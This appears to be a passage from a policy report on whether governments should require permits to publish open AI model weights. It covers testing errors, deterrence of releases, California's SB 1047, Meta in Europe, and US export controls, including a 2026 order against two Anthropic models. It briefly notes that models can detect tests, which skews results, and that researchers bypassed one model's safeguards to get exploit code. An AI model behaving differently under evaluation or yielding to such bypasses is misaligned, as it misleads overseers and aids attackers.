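The test will therefore be most useful for models far from the limit. Officials can approve a model with some confidence if it remains incompetent after expensive retraining, and refuse it if it exceeds the limit without any retraining. For models in between, they will have to rely largely on judgement. Tests this expensive also make no sense for most open models. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most-downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

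Tse and colleagues propose testing open-weight models less the further they fall behind the best closed models. As a rule for permits, this has the same flaw as a trigger based on the state of the art, because a model could qualify for lighter testing simply because closed models had improved.

A regulator would wrongly approve a model mainly when attackers do better than the testers. Attackers may have better training material, connect the model to tools that the testers didn't try, or use methods that nobody has invented yet, which a permit to publish also has to take into account. Tse and colleagues note that models can increasingly detect tests, which may make the results too favourable. A test of one model can also miss harm done through others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

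Regulators would wrongly refuse some models partly because the tests use stand-in tasks. A model may answer difficult biology questions and still be of little use to somebody who can't grow a virus, and a model that scores well on hacking is also one that defenders want. Officials might also assume an attacker who is richer than any real one, or one who could do just as well with a model that is already public. If they retrain only the applicant's model and not the ones they compare it with, as OpenAI did, the applicant's model will look more dangerous than it is.

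The two errors aren't equally serious. Larch can apply again after a mistaken refusal, with better evidence or once defences have improved, though hospitals and researchers lose the use of the model in the meantime. That justifies some margin of caution, but an authority should publish its margin and review old refusals regularly. Otherwise officials will tend to widen the margin, because they will be blamed for a disaster but hardly at all for a delay.

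## Would permits deter releases that they do not forbid?

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up something that a rule allows because the rule makes it expensive, slow or risky. Permits would have this effect if developers decided not to submit models that officials would have approved. Models that officials would rightly have refused don't count, since permits are meant to keep those unpublished. Unlike an overcautious authority's refusals, developers' decisions not to submit a model would not be on record.

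### Why a developer might not apply

Publishing weights often earns a developer little directly, because other companies can host the model and keep the income. A fairly small cost can therefore change the decision. Suppose that Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, is deciding whether to apply for a permit. Its expected gain is:

p × (V − L) − F

Here p is the chance of approval, V is what publication would be worth to Larch after the delay, L is what Larch expects to pay later for harm that others do with the model, and F is the cost of applying. If publication would bring Larch goodwill, job applicants and customers worth $8 million, the chance of approval is 75% and applying costs $2 million, then without liability Larch can expect to gain $4 million by applying. If it also expects to pay $6 million for harm once the model is published, it can expect to lose $500,000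 by applying, so it keeps the weights private. A company that expected to earn hundreds of millions by selling access to the same model would apply with or without liability.

The fixed cost of an application burdens universities, non-profits and small firms most. Delay matters more to companies that publish to be seen as leaders. Muse Spark Open was the most capable US open-weight model for less than two months before Amazon released Ergo, so the 60-day review in the Center for AI Policy's bill could have taken up all of that time.

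Uncertainty about the standard lowers a developer's estimate of p. It mainly affects developers whose models score close to a limit, and those with no staff in the capital who can ask officials what the standard requires. Fear of arbitrary refusal has a similar effect on foreign laboratories and on companies that have quarrelled with the government.

Liability for what strangers do with a released model deters the largest publishers most. A start-up with few assets can go bankrupt and pay very little, whereas Meta could lose billions. An exemption for small firms would therefore do nothing to reduce this deterrent.

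### California's SB 1047

California had a fierce debate about these effects in 2024, over a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

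The developer judged the risk itself and had up to 30 days after the release to send the Attorney General a signed statement. Nobody had to approve the statement, so this was not a permit. But the developer also bore the consequences if it judged wrongly. A permit might deter releases less in this one respect, if official approval protected the developer from later lawsuits.

Opponents predicted that the bill would especially harm open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that a compulsory kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might later be shut down. Meta warned that developers would stop publishing weights if they had to answer for what other people did with them. Some critics feared that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would take on the original developer's duties, and others that the original developer would remain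 responsible however much someone else had changed the model. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, argued more generally that the bill would have stifled innovation.

Wiener and his supporters replied that the bill would require only the richest developers to do safety testing, which most had already promised to do. They also amended it several times.

The amendments dealt with the kill switch completely, by limiting the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

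They also dealt with most of the worries about fine-tuning. A person who altered a covered model became the developer of the new model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Almost no university or volunteer group could have reached that threshold by accident. A company that crossed it took on a developer's duties for the new model. The state could have revised the thresholds for operations from 2027, but the $100 million and $10 million minimums were written into the statute, which should have reassured small firms.

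The objection about liability survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a developer's liability as limited to models it directly controlled. The final text applied that limit to the shutdown duty but not to the ban on unreasonable risk, which also covered harm done through derivatives. Larch would have had to take reasonable care that strangers' versions of its model didn't cause a disaster. A court could have judged that care by comparing Larch's safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Larch might have compared badly with closed developers, because they can monitor their users and it can't. The bill also voided any contract term that waived or shifted this liability, so the disclaimer in a standard open-source licence would not have helped.

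The definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it might have excluded a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals. This was probably a drafting error, because the safety plan had to cover the removal of safeguards, and few company lawyers would have relied on the literal reading.

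The penalties were serious but not ruinous for a company of Meta's size. The bill let only the Attorney General sue for penalties and damages, and most civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Damages would have been added to that, with no cap.

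Meta therefore had a reasonable point about liability, though it concerned future models more than existing ones. By the estimate given earlier, even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, was trained with less than half of the 10^26 operations needed for the bill to apply. The bill could have deterred releases less by protecting developers from liability if their models passed a specified tampering test before release, regardless of what others did with the models afterwards.

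Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody learned whether the predictions were right. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open models. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. A law written to meet the first objection would cover smaller models, and so probably more publishers of weights. Wiener complained that Newsom criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The state then recruited Li to a group of experts to help it develop workable rules.

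### Meta's decisions in Europe

Nobody has yet seen a general release permit for weights in operation, so there is no direct evidence of how many releases one would deter. The indirect evidence comes from other rules, and people on both sides cite what Meta did in Europe.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the European Union because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The model could handle images, video and sound as well as text. No law forbade its release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. The company wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June it had been ordered to pause training on European data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

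Meta's decision to withhold the model from the EU looks like a chilling effect, and uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law seems a more likely cause than the law's text. Britain had a nearly identical privacy law, yet Meta planned to release the model there because it found the British regulator easier to predict. It still planned to offer a larger text-only model in the EU. But Meta was in a dispute with EU regulators, and withholding a product was a good way to put pressure on them, so an outsider can't tell how much of the decision was caution and how much was bargaining.

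Meta also withheld less than the announcement suggested. It published the weights, but the licence barred companies and individuals based in the EU from building on the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a company based elsewhere may still sell Europeans a product containing the model, and may have staff in an EU office work on it. By contrast, a permit that deterred Larch from publishing at all would deprive everyone of the weights.

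A year later, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the AI Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI said it would sign the same code. The refusal is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because Meta withheld no model by refusing and still had to obey the Act.

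European rules alone don't explain Meta's later releases either. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but in August it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can handle images, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). That licence has no exclusion for Europe, although the GDPR was still in force and the Commission had gained its power to fine AI developers eight days earlier. The dispute over training data had eased by then, since the Irish privacy regulator had let Meta go ahead in 2025. The model's modest size may also have made the decision easier.

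In September, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, connected the decision to the AI Act, whose exemption for open models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. But losing the exemption would mostly mean more paperwork for Meta. Kitson reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed. Competition also matters. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese laboratories and urged Washington to support them.

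### Open releases since August 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers have kept publishing weights since. OpenAI released gpt-oss within days. The Swiss Apertus consortium prepared its documents for the EU's rules and published its models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have released several generations of theirs. Mistral is the most telling case, because The Decoder reported that it was among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Mistral still published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun.

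These releases show that developers can tolerate duties to document and test their models. They are much weaker evidence about permits, which would add a wait and the possibility of refusal. The Commission couldn't fine anyone for the first year, and the Act exempts many open models from some of the paperwork. Chinese competition also gave Western companies more reason to publish, which could have hidden a moderate deterrent effect. Any models that developers kept private are also missing from this evidence. Tencent's exclusion of the EU from its Hunyuan licences suggests that the rules, or uncertainty about them, deterred at least one large publisher.

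Mistral's case suggests some caution about what companies predict before a rule takes effect. They have good reason to exaggerate how much the rule will deter them, and they may later find that complying costs less than leaving a large market.

### The GDPR and the missing apps

The best-known attempt to count products lost to a European technology law is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and afterwards the number of new apps fell by 47%.

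The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share averaging about 3%. The fall in new apps did more harm. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers who could predict success would have abandoned only the hopeless apps, so Janßen and colleagues concluded that developers can't predict it well, and that a rule that deters marginal products will also deter some very good ones. This probably applies to open models too, since their publishers rarely know what other people will build with them.

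Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed whether the GDPR caused the loss of apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. On one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its total over the following quarters. If Google removed most of the missing apps itself, deterrence does not explain most of the loss.

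Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and thought the timing ruled them out, but they don't seem to have accounted for this purge. They also had no control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. They took this as a sign that the law had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same pattern. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared about twice as often as others, which fits either explanation.

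The evidence on new apps is stronger. Entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have caused the drop. The fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers saw the law coming, though entry might also have slowed because the market was already full of apps. The GDPR probably deterred some new apps, but the study can't establish how many.

Its most direct evidence of a chilling effect is a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. When asked what made compliance difficult, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% extra costs and 36% not knowing the details of the law. These are developers' own accounts, and the survey missed anyone who had already left the business.

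Few of these people resemble the developer of a frontier model. A company that has spent $100 million on training can afford a lawyer, and a permit limited to such companies would spare nearly everyone else the cost of applying. Makers of derivative models are much more similar to the app developers, because many are individuals or small firms that earn little from what they publish. If a permit covered their work too, many would probably react as the app developers did, and a good number would stop publishing without ever being refused a permit.

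## How has export licensing treated published software and model weights?

For decades, the United States has required licences to export some software. A licence is official permission to send a controlled item abroad or share it with foreigners. Anyone can download a file from a public website, so officials have repeatedly had to decide whether posting one counts as exporting it. Over time they have mostly stopped trying to control published files, but in June 2026 they used the same laws to force two closed AI models offline.

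### How the system works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most items in the United States are subject to the regulations, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that this doesn't mean exporting them requires a licence.

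Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases technology or source code (the program text that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, uses its California office to show controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident, it has exported the code to India. The rule doesn't apply to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

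The most important limit on export licensing for open weights is the published exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish. After that, nobody needs a licence from BIS to send it anywhere, including China.

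Some open-weight models might not meet that condition. Models released under the MIT or Apache licences clearly meet it. Muse Spark Open probably does too, because Meta's extra terms for large hosting businesses restrict commercial use more than copying. Weights that researchers may download only after promising not to share them almost certainly don't.

BIS can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

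### Encryption: from munition to email notice

During the Cold War the State Department regulated encryption as a munition, so exporting an encryption program required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that academics who presented cryptography papers at international meetings might be breaking the arms export rules. After some years of argument, the agency and researchers agreed on a voluntary review. From the early 1980s, researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them.

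The NSA seldom objected, which helped the arrangement last. But the arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper was willing to withhold it. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the arms export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security still excludes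 printed books of encryption source code from its regulations, but it may regulate the same code on a disk. Printing a frontier model's weights would be impractical, since those of Muse Spark Open would fill 816 million pages at a thousand weights a page.

The controls worked much better against companies. Netscape had products, offices and lawyers and couldn't ignore the State Department, so it gave foreign customers a version of its web browser with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days. The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary people's software for years, even though anyone determined to have it could download PGP.

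In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce's list. Anyone who wanted to post strong encryption source code online still needed a licence, because Commerce did not extend its exclusion for published software to encryption. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) shows that even Commerce's official questions and answers on publication did not apply to encryption software.

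That requirement ended in January 2000. Anyone could now post encryption source code without a licence, as long as they emailed the government the web address. In October the Commerce Department extended this rule to compiled programs that were free of charge, with the stated aim of releasing free public software from export controls (Federal Register (2000)).

Commerce removed many published encryption programs from the regulations in *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011). According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq (2011), BIS reasoned that this would not affect export policy because anybody could already download the programs. BIS has since narrowed the email requirement to source code that uses "non-standard cryptography".

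Several things undermined the export control on encryption at once. American law let people publish encryption at home, and anything published on the internet was available abroad. Foreign firms sold strong encryption products. American companies wanted those sales and needed encryption for online shopping, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under Clinton, lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls pushed buyers toward foreign alternatives. He doesn't conclude that loose controls are safe, and thinks officials have no clearly good choice.

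Foreign developers publish capable model weights, just as they publish encryption software. But a volunteer could write PGP at home, whereas only a few organizations can train a frontier model, so officials who want to stop a first release have far fewer people to watch.

### Intrusion software: a control that covered the wrong people

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members agreed to control exports of tools for creating, running or delivering "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer works. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

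BIS published a draft American version in May 2015, and security researchers criticised it. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and it covered technology for developing intrusion software as well as finished products. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program often has to send the manufacturer a technical description of the kind the draft covered. Google estimated that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

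The exclusion for published material did not solve this and in one respect made it worse. A researcher could have posted a flaw publicly without a licence, but might have needed one to tell a foreign manufacturer privately first so that it could fix the flaw.

BIS dropped the draft. American negotiators went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt sharing information about flaws and responding to attacks. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect the following March. It lets most security work go ahead without a licence but still restricts sales to certain governments and to customers who the seller knows, or has reason to know, will misuse the tools.

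The narrower control has survived because it mostly applies to businesses that have contracts and customers and can check who is buying. It doesn't require officials to stop people from publishing anything.

A licence requirement for unpublished weights could repeat the mistake of 2015. Larch might need a licence to send its weights to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, but it could skip the test and publish them without a licence. A sensible rule would exempt transfers to trusted testers.

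### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether the arms export rules covered them. The group complied, but people had already downloaded about 100,000 copies, and the files were circulating on file-sharing sites.

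Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states persuaded a federal judge to block the settlement. In January 2020 the administration moved most non-military firearms, and the technology for making them, from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Commerce's rules exclude published material, so the move would normally have freed any gun file posted online from licensing.

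Commerce added a one-paragraph exception that keeps a file for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, subject to the regulations even after somebody posts it, if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Further litigation delayed the transfer of these files from the State Department to Commerce until 2021. The State Department then told a federal court in Texas that it no longer regulated their export, as the court recorded in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

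The exception is narrow enough for officials to apply. It doesn't cover books, drawings and plans that still need work before a machine can use them. It also gives Commerce authority over a website with a known American operator, who would need a licence or a way to keep foreigners out. But Commerce can't retrieve the Liberator files, and people who share such files anonymously or from abroad have little reason to obey.

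The gun rule matters for AI mainly as a precedent that Commerce can remove a type of file from the exclusion for published material, even if the public already has such files.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

The Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mostly concerned chips, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies could not send these weights to China, Russia or other countries under arms embargoes. In most of the rest of the world, only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

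The rule exempted published weights of any size. BIS said the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. It also noted that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Politics may have contributed too. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* connects the exemption with the backlash against California's SB 1047.

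Because the rule exempted published weights, Larch would have needed a licence to send its closed weights to one customer in Shanghai but could have published them to everyone in China without one. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they were above the threshold. If a Chinese laboratory had published a very strong model, BIS would have had to stop controlling every weaker American one. This second exemption was reasonable, since there is little point in controlling a model worse than one anyone can download, but it gave foreign publishers some control over the scope of an American rule.

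Companies never really had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, that it would rescind it. Accounts of the rule's legal status since then differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it was rescinded that month. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it, and Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the rescission to the start of Trump's term, which doesn't fit the May announcement.

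Most likely, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule but never finished doing so. Jenner & Block wrote in 2025 that the department still planned to issue a formal notice. If it never did, the weight controls remain in the regulations and officials could start enforcing them again without writing a new rule. Renewed enforcement wouldn't affect open weights, which the rule exempts.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

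Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Lutnick gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. He also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

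Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the order a misunderstanding. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

Both sides agree that researchers, whom Anthropic later identified as Amazon's, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials told Anthropic's side of the industry little about their evidence. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which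 had exposed a few minor, known flaws.

When the dispute ended, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The technique had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

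If those tests were fair, the government took a monitored model away from its users while anyone could still get the same help from an unmonitored one. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported. Officials may have feared that a better version of the technique would unlock much more of what Mythos 5 could do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't settle the question.

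Lutnick relied on two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously supports a ban on every foreigner, and Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

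Using a model on somebody else's computer may not count as an export, since the user never gets the weights. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules when no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

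The government's best reply is that answers can contain controlled technology, such as instructions for an attack, and that foreign laboratories can learn from large numbers of answers by distillation. Rozenshtein finds the first argument at least plausible, though Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick had restricted the models, not particular answers. On the second, the Review compares distillation to working out source code from object code. That is also possible, but releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

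On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them by the same standard.

Commerce partly relented on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The government thus approved Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before Fable 5, presumably because it knew who would be using it.

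Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

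No court ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm also complained that Lutnick had set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no way to appeal.

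In July, Kessler defended the use of "is informed" letters, testifying that they don't need the review by other departments that licence applications go through (S&P Global, 2026). He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary review process. It is unclear whether those tools would also work on open-weight developers.

### Could the same order reach published weights?

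If Larch published its weights under the MIT licence on Monday and received a letter like Anthropic's on Tuesday, it could keep its download page up without breaking the Export Administration Regulations. The military-intelligence regulation lets BIS require licences only for items subject to those regulations, and the weights stopped being subject to them when Larch published them. Larch might still take the page down to avoid a dispute.

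The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in the published exclusion. This seems doubtful, because the exclusion depends on making the software itself available, and the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download it. The argument would be much stronger for Muse Spark Open.

Some controls would still apply to Larch after publication. An improved version of the model that Larch kept private would be a new unpublished item, and so would a private version fine-tuned by another American company. BIS also bars Americans from knowingly supporting military-intelligence work in countries such as China, even when the items involved are outside the regulations, so Larch could not send engineers to install its free model for the Chinese military. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that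 controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right points. Officials could also control the chips that people need to run a large model.

### Could it stop a release that has not happened yet?

The case is harder to decide if the letter arrives on Friday and Larch plans to publish on Monday. The weights are still private, so they are subject to the regulations, and BIS can stop Larch from sending them to a foreign partner over the weekend. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. It is less clear whether Larch needs a licence to post them for everyone.

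Larch would argue that posting the weights takes them outside the regulations. It could cite an official answer, which Commerce used for many years, that a scientist needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal because the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question" (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*). It could also point to the gun exception. BIS would have had less need for a special rule for one kind of file if it could already use a licence requirement to stop people from posting files.

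Commerce would reply that it has since replaced those questions and answers, and that they concerned a research paper rather than a working product. The current exclusion applies when technology or software "has been made available to the public". Nobody had made Larch's weights available on Friday, so the letter already applied, and uploading them to a server that foreigners can reach would export them. The current text separately protects drafts that authors send to journals and conferences, which would be unnecessary if every step toward publication were exempt.

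Larch has the better argument, since the regulations list posting on the internet as a way to publish and nowhere require permission for it. But few companies would test that argument in court. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry up to 20 years in prison, and Larch's managers would be relying on an untested reading of one regulation. They would probably postpone the release and negotiate, as Anthropic did. The letter could therefore work as a temporary permit requirement even if a court would have rejected it.

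Officials would need to know about the release in time and send a letter to everyone who held a copy. Larch might already have given the weights to several hosting companies so that they could offer the model on the first day. A letter addressed only to Larch would not clearly bind those companies.

This also gives developers a bad incentive. A company that tells officials its plans, or lets them test the weights, gives them time to send a letter. If it publishes without warning, the exclusion protects it. Closed developers might cooperate with the voluntary review because of Kessler's remark about tools, but an open developer could respond to it by keeping quiet.

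### Changing the exclusion

Commerce could remove this uncertainty by amending its own regulations, because the exclusion for published material is not in the Export Control Reform Act. BIS states in the regulations that they show how far it has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. An exception to the exclusion for weights above a certain level of ability could be as short as the one for gun files. It would turn the export license into a permit to publish those weights, although whether the Constitution would allow that is a separate question.

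Such an exception would be harder to apply than it looks. The gun rule covers a file even after other people have posted it, and any item in the United States is subject to the regulations unless an exclusion applies. If BIS copied that approach for model weights, a Chinese model stored on an American server would become an American-controlled item, and Hugging Face might need a licence to let someone in China download it. BIS could avoid this by requiring a licence only for a model's first publication and exempting weights that are already public. That would at least concentrate the control on the few companies able to train such models, and encryption controls were also most effective at restraining companies.

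## How have governments treated publication of dangerous nuclear and biological research?

American export rules mostly don't restrict information that has already been published. Congress chose a much stricter rule for nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret even if a private person works it out alone. In biology, governments have relied mainly on advice to journals and the terms of research grants, although the Netherlands once required a permit for a scientific paper.

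### The physicists' silence

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 it reported that each split released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible. The Americans then published their own results.

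A second attempt in 1940 went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. No law required authors to comply. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper suggesting that common uranium could be turned into a new bomb material, now called plutonium. Enrico Fermi's group did not publish its results on how well graphite worked in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied on scarce heavy water instead. This may have slowed them, though historians disagree about how much.

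The lack of publications was also a clue to the secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Information that is secret from the start

After the war Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created the category "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special materials they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category.

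Lawyers call restricted data under the US Atomic Energy Act "born secret" because they are secret from the moment they exist, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Act makes no exception for a private person who works from public sources. Someone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

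The Act might already apply to some model weights. It covers any document or information "involving or incorporating" restricted data, which could include weights from which a user can extract a real weapon design. This argument is untested, and prosecutors would still have to prove what the developer knew. The Act also doesn't cover hacking or biological weapons.

### The Progressive case

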